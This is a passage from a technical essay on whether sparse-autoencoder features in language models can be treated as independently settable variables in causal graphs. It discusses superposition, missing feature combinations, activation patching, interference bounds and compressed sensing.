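A defender of feature graphs could reply that the variables should be the coefficients, not the readouts. A researcher can choose any n coefficients c, multiply them by the feature directions and write the result, Dc, into the network. On this view, the researcher can set every combination, which meets the formal condition.

The trouble is that different lists of coefficients can produce the same activation. The matrix D has m rows and n columns, so the equation Dz = 0 has nonzero solutions, which form a space of at least n − m dimensions. For any such z,

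D(c + z) = Dc

In the three-direction example, z can be any multiple of (1, 1, 1), so the coefficients (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) all produce the activation (1, 0). Every later layer receives only the activation, so the network responds the same way whichever of the three the researcher intended to set.

A researcher can therefore choose any coefficients, but setting all three features to 1 puts the network in the same state as setting all three to 0. Weslake also requires that two values of a variable count as distinct only if they represent distinct properties. He states this for single variables. If it extends to combinations of values, these two settings do not count as distinct combinations here, because they represent the same property of the network.

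An activation of (1, 0) on an ordinary input is consistent with feature 1 having the value 1, 2 or 0. Without a further rule for choosing among these, feature 1 has no definite value in that activation. This differs from the earlier example, where X affected Y directly and through Z, and the two effects cancelled. There, an experimenter could hold Z fixed and observe the direct effect of X. The example therefore does not support the claim that the coefficients are genuine causes whose effects happen to cancel.

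Some rules do give each activation exactly one list of coefficients. In the example, one could require that no coefficient is negative and that at least one of the three is zero, so (1, 0) can only mean (1, 0, 0). But this rule works by excluding combinations such as (1, 1, 1). Any rule that gives each activation a single list must exclude some combinations, so the defender cannot have both unrestricted coefficients and definite feature values.

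### An audit of inert features

In the simplest case of superposition, two features share one dimension by having opposite directions, f and −f. A ReLU encoder with a readout for each direction can detect either feature alone, but when both are present at equal strength, they cancel and the encoder detects neither. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, traces a practical failure of sparse autoencoders to such pairs.

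Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time and some more important than others. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained two TopK autoencoders on the network's activations, each with a dictionary of 128 directions. The better autoencoder kept 4 coefficients at a time, and the other, which was deliberately poor, kept 13.

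Bal matched each of the 22 features to the closest dictionary direction, ignoring sign, and counted the feature as recovered if the cosine between them was at least 0.90. Bal then presented the feature on its own 500 times and checked whether the matching direction's coefficient was ever above zero. If it never was, Bal called the match causally inert, since deleting a coefficient that is already zero has no effect.

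| | Better autoencoder | Poor autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered but inert | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Cosines of the inert matches | 0.9997 and 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994 and 0.9995 |

All five inert matches involved a pair of features with almost exactly opposite directions in the small network. In the better autoencoder, for instance, one dictionary direction was the best match for both feature 1 and feature 8. Because the encoder passes only positive scores, that direction's coefficient was above zero every time feature 1 appeared and never when feature 8 did.

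Bal could still use the same direction to change the network's output for feature 8. Forcing the direction's coefficient to a negative value raised that output by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. For the other four inert matches, the ratio was between 143 and 261. A researcher could therefore steer these features with directions that were useless for detecting them.

Bal concludes that better training would not remove this kind of inertness, but the evidence for that is weaker. A dictionary with 128 directions has room for both f and −f, and a ReLU encoder that had both could detect each feature of the pair. Because the matching ignores sign, it could also pair a feature with the direction that points the wrong way even when the dictionary contains the right one. No dictionary can remove the cancellation that occurs when both features are present, but the audit did not test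 this because it presented features one at a time.

The abstract gives a much higher figure, 77% of recovered features in the poor autoencoder, which comes from an earlier run where 17 of the 22 matches were inert. Bal reports only one of the 17 as reaching the 0.90 threshold, and attributes most of the inert matches to coefficients competing for the limited places in the TopK step, not to opposite pairs. The later results come from one training run of one small network.

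Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. At a lower matching threshold of 0.5, seven concepts had a matching direction, and one of the seven matches was inert. One dictionary direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This might be because features share a direction, or only because the prompts define each concept crudely.

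### What the argument leaves open

The dimension argument rules out some combinations of features, but a particular graph may not need any of them. It doesn't restrict a graph with up to m features per activation, provided their readout weights are linearly independent. The graph for the Dallas question has four nodes, far fewer than m in any modern language model. Even the larger circuits found in Gemma 2 2B average about 410 to 1,200 scored features per layer, compared with 2,304 dimensions.

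Linearly independent features can still be hard to set. If two readouts have weights of length one that are only one degree apart, setting one readout to 1 and the other to 0 requires an activation of length 57 or more, which may be far outside the range the network normally produces. Features left out of the graph also change. Once a researcher has fixed m independent readouts, every other linear readout of that activation is fixed too, and some of these may affect the output by routes the graph does not show.

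The bound on the number of achievable on/off patterns is also less restrictive if only a few features are on at once. A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2^259 patterns with at most 20 features on, far below the bound of roughly 2^14,400, so counting alone does not rule any of them out. Grivas and colleagues go further and prove that, with suitable weights, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to achieve every pattern with at most k features on, however many features there are. For 20 features at a time, that is 41 dimensions.

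This guarantee covers which features are on, not how strong they are, and it depends on specially constructed weights that a trained network need not have. The region of activations that produces a pattern can also be extremely small. As Grivas and colleagues added labels to their construction, the regions for some patterns with three or more active labels became too small for their solver to find at a precision of 10^−8. Adding 16 dimensions with random weights made the regions larger. So even when a pattern is achievable, a slight disturbance to the activation could switch another feature on or off.

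## The case against: feature combinations that never occur

The dimension argument does not apply to a small graph over perpendicular features, because a researcher can write any combination of the features into the activation. But some of those combinations may never occur on ordinary inputs, in which case training has not shaped the network's response to them.

### Why combinations go missing

Some combinations are logically impossible, such as a sentence written entirely in French and entirely in Russian. A researcher can still add both feature directions to an activation, but no text could have both features, so it is unclear what "both on" would mean. By Woodward's standard, these two features cannot both be variables in one causal graph, though a single variable for the language of the sentence could replace them.

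Other combinations are missing because of regularities in the world or in what people write. One example is "Dallas" and "California" being active while "Texas" is inactive. Woodward's standard allows this combination, however rare it is.

Features can also restrict each other because of the shape in which a network arranges them. Shi and colleagues note that some language models place the days of the week on a circle in a plane. Suppose Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps, so that a day at angle θ has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). A researcher could treat each of the plane's two perpendicular axes as a feature. But the squares of the coordinates add up to 1 for every day, so if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0. This would hold even if all seven days were equally common in text.

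Whether both coordinates can equal 1 depends on how the researcher defines the variables. If they are the cosine and sine of a single angle, the combination is mathematically impossible. If they are two readouts, the researcher can write (1, 1) into the activation, but the result does not correspond to any day.

### Factorized support

The support of a variable is the set of values it takes with nonzero probability. Several variables have *factorized* (or independent) support when their joint support is the product of their separate supports:

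S(z_1, …, z_k) = S(z_1) × … × S(z_k)

This means that any values the variables take separately also occur together. Statistical independence is a stronger condition, because it also fixes how often they occur together. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, illustrate the difference with pictures of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. With invented percentages:

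| Distribution | Cow on grass | Cow on sand | Camel on grass | Camel on sand | Independent | Factorized support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No association | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Strong association | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | No | Yes |
| One combination missing | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% | No | No |

Correlation is a poor guide to whether a combination is missing. The animal and the background in the second row have a correlation of 0.8, but every combination of the two occurs. Two features that are each active on 1% of tokens, but never on the same token, have a correlation of only −0.01.

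Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, derived the factorized support condition from a causal definition of separate variables. Roth and colleagues reached it independently while looking for a way to learn separate factors from correlated data. Wang and Jordan consider variables that do not affect one another but may share a hidden common cause, such as an animal's fur colour and number of legs, which both depend on its genes. They assume "positivity", which means that no value of the common cause rules out any value of the variables, and prove that the variables must then have factorized support, however strongly the common cause correlates them.

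If a combination never occurs, either one variable affects the other or a common cause makes some values impossible. For example, Wang and Jordan expect that in a set of animal photographs, "the animal is a rabbit" will rule out "the background is the sea".

If features form a causal graph, some combinations should be missing. If "Dallas" activates "Texas", ordinary text should rarely or never produce "Dallas" on and "Texas" off. Factorized support is a test for variables with no arrows between them, so features that influence each other can fail it even if an experimenter can set each one separately. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) uses the fact that interventions make supports independent, because a variable's usual causes no longer limit its range once an experimenter controls it. Factorized support on ordinary inputs is good evidence that features can be set independently,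 but its absence does not prove that they cannot.

### Causally separable concepts

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to language. Their concepts are properties of the word a model outputs, such as whether it is English or French. Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output, so each can vary independently. Language and gender are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The contrasts English–French and English–Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English into both French and Russian at once.

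The ordinary angle between two concept directions has no fixed meaning in a model's final layer, because one can stretch or skew the space of word vectors and adjust the activations to compensate without changing the output probabilities. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a "causal inner product", which by definition makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They also prove that if a concept has a suitable direction, adding that direction to the final activation raises the concept's probability without changing the probability of any concept causally separable from it.

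This is close to what a causal graph needs, but it covers only the model's output probabilities and separable concepts. Also, although separable concepts get perpendicular directions, finding perpendicular directions does not guarantee that the concepts are separable. The two axes of the days-of-the-week plane, for example, are perpendicular but do not represent separable concepts.

Separable concepts can still be correlated in ordinary text. French text might be mostly about men, for example. Park and colleagues assume only that the concepts are unrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary.

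*When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the framework to contrasts between languages, restates the definition, calling two concepts causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. If a model represented every combination of city and state but changed the state whenever someone changed the city, the two concepts would meet the original definition but not this one.

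### Why patching leaves the disc

Activation patching can create new combinations even when every value it uses is natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v, and build a new activation from the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other:

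c + (u_1, v_2)

Combining the first coordinate of activation u with the second coordinate of activation v gives a new activation, (u_1, v_2). Its distance from the centre of the disc is √(u_1² + v_2²). If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the new one is √2 · r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge.

If both activations are drawn uniformly from the disc, about one patch in ten gives a point outside it. If they lie on a circle, most patches give a point off the circle, because the middle is empty too. With Monday at (1, 0), combining coordinates from two different days gives a point off the circle in 36 of 42 cases. For example, Monday's first coordinate and Wednesday's second give (1, 0.97), which is roughly in the direction of Tuesday but 40% too far out. A later layer that read only the angle would treat this mixture as Tuesday.

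Grant and colleagues also prove more generally that coordinate patches always keep activations inside a set if and only if the set is the product of the ranges of its coordinates. If the set is such a product, a patched activation stays inside it because patching only swaps one permitted value for another. Conversely, suppose every patch stays inside the set, and choose any value that occurs for each coordinate. Start with an activation that has the chosen first value, then patch in the second value from an activation that has it, and so on. Each step stays inside the set, so the set already contained the final activation, which has all the chosen values. This product condition is factorized support, applied to the coordinates of an activation.

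If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Without convexity, it can be something else, such as the four corners of a square with sides parallel to the axes, where every patch produces one of the same four corners. The paper's main text therefore slightly overstates the result when it says that every shape except such a box fails. This exception matters for on/off features, which are safe to patch as long as all of their combinations occur.

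The axes here are the directions along which the researcher patches. Choosing different directions can turn a tilted rectangle into a safe box, but no choice of perpendicular directions does this for a disc. Wang and Jordan measure how far a set is from being a full box. They rescale each variable to run from 0 to 1 and find the point in the full box that is farthest from the set. That point's distance from the set is 0 for a box, 0.21 for a disc and 0.5 for a circle, where the farthest point is the centre.

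Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures from the natural distribution, which later layers ignore, from harmful ones. The theorem establishes only that patching enough pairs of activations will cause departures, which may be of either kind.

### How networks arrange correlated features

Overlapping directions and missing combinations are separate problems in principle, but training connects them. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to be active together received perpendicular directions when there was room. With less room, their directions moved close together, so each feature raised the other's readout. With even less, the network merged them by keeping their sum, (a + b)/√2, and dropping their difference, (a − b)/√2. Nobody can then set a without b, because the activation no longer distinguishes them.

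Features that were never active together in the data tended to interfere, often by taking opposite directions. If an experimenter switches on two opposite features, they cancel, so the activation cannot represent both at once.

Those experiments used artificial features with simple correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text from Wikipedia. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage and trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct these lists. When the layer was narrow, or when training penalised large weights, the autoencoders arranged words so that interference helped reconstruction. "December" raised the readout of "Christmas", which is usually right when "December" is in the passage. If all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. The months formed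 a circle, because January appears with December and February more often than with August.

This changes the earlier picture, in which interference was mostly noise for a later nonlinear step to remove. It also makes features harder to set independently. One of these autoencoders barely recovered "Beatles" when it was the only word present. On real passages, it recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. A causal test of "Beatles" would switch the feature on while holding the others fixed, perhaps at zero, where the network barely recovers it. These networks are far simpler than language models, though Prieto and colleagues point out that language models also group related features and arrange months in a circle.

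Circles can also form when features are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on data in which the numbers were uncorrelated. The network represented each number by sines and cosines, which again lie on circles. Accuracy was 94% when only these coordinates were kept, and fell from 100% to 3% when they were removed. The network computes with these coordinates, so they are good candidates for the variables of a causal graph, but some combinations of their values never occur on any input.

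### Which dictionary features occur together

In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke summarises a 2024 study with Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom that found clusters of dictionary features in GPT-2 small that tend to be active together. The features in some clusters combine to express a more specific meaning, and those in others help to resolve ambiguous language. Most of the features still had an understandable meaning of their own. The clusters were smaller and rarer in larger dictionaries, so part of the dependence comes from the coarse features of small dictionaries and not from the network.

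In a comment on the post *Broken Latents*, Clarke describes one such cluster, with a feature for each day of the week and another that marks whether a space comes before the word. When the space feature and a day feature are both active, each is at roughly half strength. Setting both to full strength would produce a combination the dictionary does not normally return, even though a space before "Monday" is ordinary.

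*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures co-occurrence across a whole dictionary by scoring each pair of features, from 0 to 1, on how much knowing whether one is active reduces uncertainty about the other. Grouping the features connected by the top 1% of pairs produced 814 clusters of at least four features. There is a top 1% however weak the dependence is, so the number of clusters does not show its strength. The score is also poor at detecting combinations that never occur, since two features that are each active on 1% of samples and never together would score only about 0.002.

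Co-occurrence affects which features a dictionary contains. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) finds that its training algorithm can recover all features only if their co-occurrence stays below a critical level. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes autoencoders that learn a common combination of two features as a single feature. A commenter explains that the activations don't indicate which directions the experimenters had in mind. If two features always appear together at related strengths, directions for their sum and difference can describe the data as well as the original two.

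Mueller and colleagues varied how often pairs of concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together in the labelled sentences used to train dictionaries and other tools. Most methods, including methods trained with the correct labels, got worse at identifying the concepts once the correlation passed 0.5. Without further assumptions, no method can separate two concepts that always occur together, though in theory a couple of examples of one concept without the other are enough.

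But steering still caused spillover after the correlation was removed by learning the dictionaries from data that mixed every concept evenly. Missing combinations are therefore not the only obstacle to setting features independently.

### Whether absent means impossible

A defender of feature graphs can reply that a combination absent from a sample may still be possible, which is true for most pairs of features. The dictionary of 65,536 directions for Gemma 2 2B, with at most 20 active on each token, contains about 2.1 billion pairs of features, and at most 190 of them can occur on any one token. A sample of a million tokens must therefore miss at least 91% of the pairs, regardless of which ones the network can produce.

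Rare features make it harder to tell whether a combination never occurs. Two unrelated features that are each active on one token in 10,000 should be active together on about one token in 100 million. A sample of a million tokens would probably contain no such token, but a training corpus of a trillion would contain about 10,000. Training may well have shaped the network's response to a combination that a researcher has never observed.

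Roth and colleagues accept that no finite dataset can show every combination of many factors, and they doubt that every combination is even possible, so they check factors in pairs. This is practical, but it can miss restrictions that involve three or more features, such as one feature being on exactly when only one of two others is on.

Researchers can write text designed to produce a missing combination, such as a story in which Dallas is a city in California, and check which features become active. If "Dallas" and "California" are active and "Texas" is not, the combination can occur naturally, and it was missing from the sample only because people rarely write such text. If "Texas" is active anyway, the network itself may be maintaining the link between "Dallas" and "Texas".

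For the days of the week, however, new sentences only add points on the circle and leave the corners of the surrounding square empty. The reply is weakest here because the gap comes from how the network represents days, not from how often people mention them. To keep the two coordinates as variables, a researcher would have to add the constraint between them to the causal model.

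## The case for: near independence when few features are active

Both objections so far concern feature combinations in general, but a network uses only a few features at a time. The dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 directions, and at most 20 are active on any token. A defender of feature graphs can argue that with so few active, each feature barely changes the readouts of the others, and the network's nonlinear steps remove most of the remaining interference. Features would then be close enough to independent for a causal graph to be useful.

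### Why rare features can share dimensions

Suppose two features are each on with probability p, independently, and the network has only one dimension for them. Shi and colleagues compare storing one feature with storing both. If the network stores one and drops the other, its expected squared error is p. If it gives them opposite directions and reads each with a ReLU, it makes mistakes only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It then misses both, so the expected error is 2p². For p = 5%, the expected error is 0.05 when the network drops a feature and 0.005 when the features share the dimension. The ReLU is essential because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

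Elhage and colleagues explain the trade-off in larger toy networks by splitting the training error according to how many features are active. When features are rare, most of the error comes from inputs with a single active feature. If feature i is on at strength 1, its interference with feature j adds

ReLU(f_j · f_i + b_j)²

to the error, where b_j is a constant, or bias, that the network learns. A negative overlap costs nothing, because the ReLU sets it to zero, and a negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. Without the ReLU, every overlap has a cost, and the network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

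When five directions of length one are arranged as a pentagon, each has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. A bias of −0.31 removes the stray readouts but also lowers the active feature's readout from 1 to 0.69. If the network lengthens the directions to 1.2 and uses a bias of −0.45, the active feature's readout is about 1 again and the others are zero.

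Errors grow as more features are active at once. In the toy model of *Emergent phases of superposition*, once the layer is wide enough to represent every feature, doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the error. The paper also links the width at which trained models start to represent every feature to the width at which a single threshold step can read them all. If this carries over to real models, a network that represents all its features is also wide enough for them to be read this way.

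### The worst case and the typical case

Suppose k features are active, with coefficients c_j and directions of length one. Reading feature i along its own direction gives

f_i · x = c_i + Σ c_j (f_i · f_j)

where the sum runs over the other active features and is the error in the readout. If no two directions have a cosine larger than μ in size, and no coefficient is larger than c_max, then

|error| ≤ k · μ · c_max

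The largest cosine μ is the simplest measure of a dictionary's coherence, and the Welch bound limits how small it can be. The matrix of all inner products, DᵀD, has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those m are equal, which makes it n²/m. This is also the sum of all the squared inner products. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

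root-mean-square cosine ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions it is 0.0205.

If 20 features are active at unit size with random signs, their effects on another readout partly cancel, leaving a typical interference of √20 × 0.0205, or about 0.09. An active feature reads about 1, so a threshold of 0.5 easily separates it from this interference.

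Random directions nearly reach the Welch bound, with a root-mean-square cosine of 0.0208. Treating their interference as normally distributed gives an estimate of how many of the 65,536 readouts would be wrong by more than 0.5:

| Active features | Typical disturbance | Readouts wrong by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.15 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1,070 |

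With 20 active features, an error this large would occur on about one token in 200. If a researcher switches on one more feature or swaps one for another, about 20 are still active, so almost the same estimate applies. This is the strongest form of the defence because it only requires combinations near those the network normally uses to be possible.

The worst-case bound is much higher than the estimate for the typical case, which assumes that the errors partly cancel. Among the 2.1 billion pairs of random directions, the largest cosine would be about 0.13, so the bound for 20 active unit features is 20 × 0.13 = 2.6, more than twice the signal. It guarantees an error below 0.5 only when at most three features are active.

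Near independence also depends on when a later layer applies its threshold. Adding one unit of a feature changes each of the other 65,535 readouts by only about 0.02, but the squares of these changes add up to about 27, compared with 1 for the intended change. A layer that applies a threshold to each readout removes nearly all of this interference, but a layer that first adds up many raw readouts may not.

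### A steering coefficient of 200

Miller and colleagues inserted features with a coefficient of 200. At the Welch bound, this moves the readout of a typical other feature by 200 × 0.0205 = 4.1. That would be about four times the strength of an active feature if coefficients were normally about 1, but only about 4% of it if they were normally about 100.

The disturbance from an inserted feature is better compared with the interference that the network already handles. Twenty active features with coefficients of size s disturb another readout by about 0.09s. A single inserted feature disturbs that readout more only if its coefficient is above √20s, or about 4.5s. An inserted coefficient of 200 therefore stays within the normal level of interference if natural coefficients are above about 45.

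Miller and colleagues chose the coefficient by its effect. They wanted to replace one first name with another in maths problems, and with coefficients of 100 or more, the original name remained in at most 1% of cases. This shows that the intervention was strong enough to replace the name, but not whether it was close to the feature's natural strength.

### Compressed sensing

The mathematics of compressed sensing explains when a short list of measurements is enough to recover a long list of numbers that are mostly zero. Here, the measurements are the m entries of an activation and the long list holds the n coefficients. For a suitable dictionary, every list with at most k nonzero coefficients can be recovered exactly if m is at least some constant times

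k log(n/k)

The recovery method picks the coefficient list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that produce the activation. The number of dimensions it needs scales with k log(n/k), which is about 162 for k = 20 active features and n = 65,536 total features, using natural logarithms. Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are about 14 times that, although the requirement also includes a constant factor that depends on the dictionary.

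Sparsity partly answers the objection that different coefficients can produce the same activation. If two different lists, each with at most k nonzero coefficients, gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero coefficients and would produce zero. If no set of 2k directions can cancel out in this way, each activation has at most one sparse list, so its features have definite values. The list is guaranteed to be unique if k < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the coherence, a sufficient condition that Miller and colleagues restate. A dictionary whose cosines all matched the Welch bound would allow up to 24 active features. With a largest cosine of 0.13, the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to four, though other proofs give higher limits for random directions.

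The recovery method is a search, whereas a single network layer applies fixed weights and then a simple nonlinear step. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that fixed weights need much more width. To read every combination of up to k features accurately, the width must grow almost as fast as k², even with a threshold added.

The proof relies on features that interfere in the same direction. If the layer is too narrow, some feature has at least 2k others that each disturb its readout by more than ε/k, where ε is the permitted error. At least k of these disturbances have the same sign, so switching on those k features together produces an error greater than ε. For the Gemma example with a permitted error of 0.5, the paper's construction with random directions would need about 71,000 dimensions, more than the number of features.

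The requirement is much weaker if the readout can fail on a few combinations. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features and random directions. Without other noise, every readout is accurate to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

For 20 features, 2,304 dimensions and ε = 0.5, this limits the failure probability to 7%. The normal approximation used in the table above gives a value closer to 0.5%.

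| Combinations to recover | Type of readout | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| All with up to k active features | Search for a sparse list | Order of k log(n/k) |
| All with up to k active features | Fixed weights, with or without thresholds | Nearly k², times a logarithm |
| Most with k active features | Fixed weights, random directions | Order of k log n |

Interference depends on the readout weights as well as the feature directions, so features with overlapping directions don't always interfere. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case, a dictionary in which all the directions are nearly parallel but fixed weights still read every sparse combination accurately. The cosine similarities between directions can therefore overstate the interference that occurs when the network's later layers read the features.

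### Computing with features in superposition

A causal graph describes how a network computes new features from old ones, so the old features must be usable in computation as well as readable. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, and it did this by sharing neurons between features.

Most of the theory concerns pairwise ANDs, which are features that are on when two others are both on. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues in which each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only when at least two of its features are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B gives a readout of "A and B". Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but rarely when few features are active. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) explains how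 to extend the construction to many steps by alternating layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. But the guarantees are asymptotic, and one version needs a number of neurons proportional to (log n)⁸ for n features. Shi and colleagues put this at about 25 billion neurons for a million features, ignoring the constant factor.

Computing features takes far more dimensions than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks with a fixed number of layers and limited-precision weights. Storing N sparse on/off features takes on the order of log N dimensions, but a network that can be configured to compute any chosen list of N pairwise ANDs needs a width of at least order √(N log N). So a layer of width m can store exponentially many features but compute only about m² new ones.

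In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate more precisely how wide an activation must be for one threshold layer to read every pairwise AND. For random directions and k active features out of n, with k much smaller than n, the required width is about 8k log n if the threshold is midway between "one on" and "both on", and 2k log n with the best threshold. Their finite-size estimates for 20 active features out of 65,536 are roughly 2,700 and 1,700 dimensions, so Gemma's 2,304 would be enough only with a well-chosen threshold. They also find that errors cluster, because many ANDs depend on the same readout. Spillover on one feature could therefore affect many later features at once.

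These results show what weights could do, but there is less evidence about what networks learn in training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that small networks trained on the pairwise-AND problem learn dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the 2024 construction. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) examined a network of 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of 100 features. They traced its apparent success to the mixing of other features into the target outputs. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage disappeared without the mixing.

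Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network computed only half of the 100 features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it computed all of them about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features.

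They then intervened on the network. For every pair of features that used the same number of neurons, they copied the values that one feature produced onto the other's neurons. The network's largest output was the second feature's every time. This is good evidence that an experimenter can set features that share neurons, but they set only one feature at a time and checked only which output was largest. The network also made all its outputs too small, which limited how much active features leaked into the outputs of inactive ones.

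### Tolerance of small disturbances

If features are in superposition, later layers receive some interference on every input, so training should make them tolerate it. An intervention that adds no more interference than usual might then have little unintended effect.

Miller and colleagues provide indirect evidence for near independence. When they varied the coefficient of the inserted name from 10 to 500, accuracy on the maths problems stayed between 60.1% and 65.8% across all their dictionaries. But the answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on the name of the person in it, and many smaller changes wouldn't show up in accuracy.

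Vompa's experiments suggest that the size of a disturbance poorly predicts its effect. Vompa replaced activations in Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with dictionary reconstructions that used at most 32 features. One reconstruction captured 99.89% of the variance and raised the model's prediction loss from 1.98 to 2.08. Another, from a different encoder, captured 99.90% and raised the loss by 0.04. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, a reconstruction that captured 70% of the variance raised the loss from 1.70 to 1.75. This may be partly because a few very large activations account for most of the variance in the language model, so a reconstruction can capture nearly all the variance while getting much of the rest wrong.

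Some small disturbances have large effects, as in adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give the wrong output. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, varied the amount of superposition in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and found that it controlled how vulnerable the networks were to such changes. An attacker can choose changes whose interference adds up instead of cancelling, so the total grows with k rather than √k. A researcher steering a feature may do the same by accident if the feature's direction overlaps with those of many related features.

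### Limits of the sparsity defence

The defence covers only combinations with few active features, but a missing arrow in a causal graph applies to every setting of the other variables. In a graph of 50 on/off features, only about 10% of the settings have 20 or fewer features on. Features outside the graph are also active on each token, so even fewer of the graph's features can be on if the total is to stay small. The defence therefore supports a weaker reading of the graph, in which a missing arrow means one feature has no effect on another while few features are active.

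Trained dictionaries also need not come close to the Welch bound. Miller and colleagues found that features did not become nearly perpendicular unless training penalised their overlap. Even a dictionary with a low average overlap can contain groups of features that overlap heavily. Suppose a feature has ten neighbours with a cosine of 0.5 and otherwise matches the Welch bound. Its root-mean-square cosine rises only from 0.0205 to 0.0214, but any change a researcher makes to the feature also changes each of those ten neighbours by half as much. The neighbours are likely to be related features, which are often the ones a causal graph needs to distinguish.

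The dictionary must also contain the features that the network uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a sparse dictionary is essentially unique if the inputs richly cover every combination of K features, where K is the largest number active at once. Real text probably does not meet this condition, because many combinations never occur. Even so, in their experiments on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 directions had matches in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These results suggest that many dictionary features are not accidents of training, though a stable feature may still overlap with its neighbours.

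The assumption of random signs is the most doubtful part of the calculation. If 20 active features each had a cosine of 0.1 with another feature, the disturbance would be about 0.45 with random signs but 2 if they all had the same sign. Training can make related features reinforce one another, as with "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia autoencoders. Vompa points out that a model may also need to understand "Christmas in July", where the usual support from "December" is missing. An experimenter who switches "December" off while holding "Christmas" on removes the same support, even though very few features are active.

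## The case for changing the dictionary or the variables

The sparsity defence is weakest where related features have overlapping directions that reinforce one another. One response is that the variables were poorly chosen. Dong replaces total cholesterol with its two components, and a researcher whose features interfere with each other can likewise look for better variables. She can train a dictionary whose directions overlap less, or replace dictionary features with a few perpendicular subspaces, each learned for one variable.

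### Independent causal mechanisms

Miller and colleagues start from the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the rule that determines a variable from its direct causes. Under this principle, changing one mechanism neither alters the others nor gives information about them. In the graph of the Dallas question, for example, changing the rule that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" should not change the rule that leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin".

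This principle is close to the modularity that Cartwright disputes, and it concerns mechanisms rather than directions. Even when two features do not interfere, later layers may combine them so that the effect of one depends on the other. The principle therefore gives a reason to reduce overlap, but it does not prove that less overlap makes mechanisms independent.

### A bound on the mismatch after an intervention

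The theorem of Miller and colleagues compares an ideal output with the output of a model that stores its features in superposition. Let z be the list of intended values of n features whose directions have length one. The ideal output multiplies z by a matrix A to get a list of scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model does the same with the values it can read back from the activation, DᵀDz. An experimenter then adds δ to feature j in both. Averaged over all the features she could have chosen, the expected squared distance between the two lists of probabilities satisfies

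mismatch ≤ ½‖A‖² · E‖(DᵀD − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² · δ²(n − 1)q

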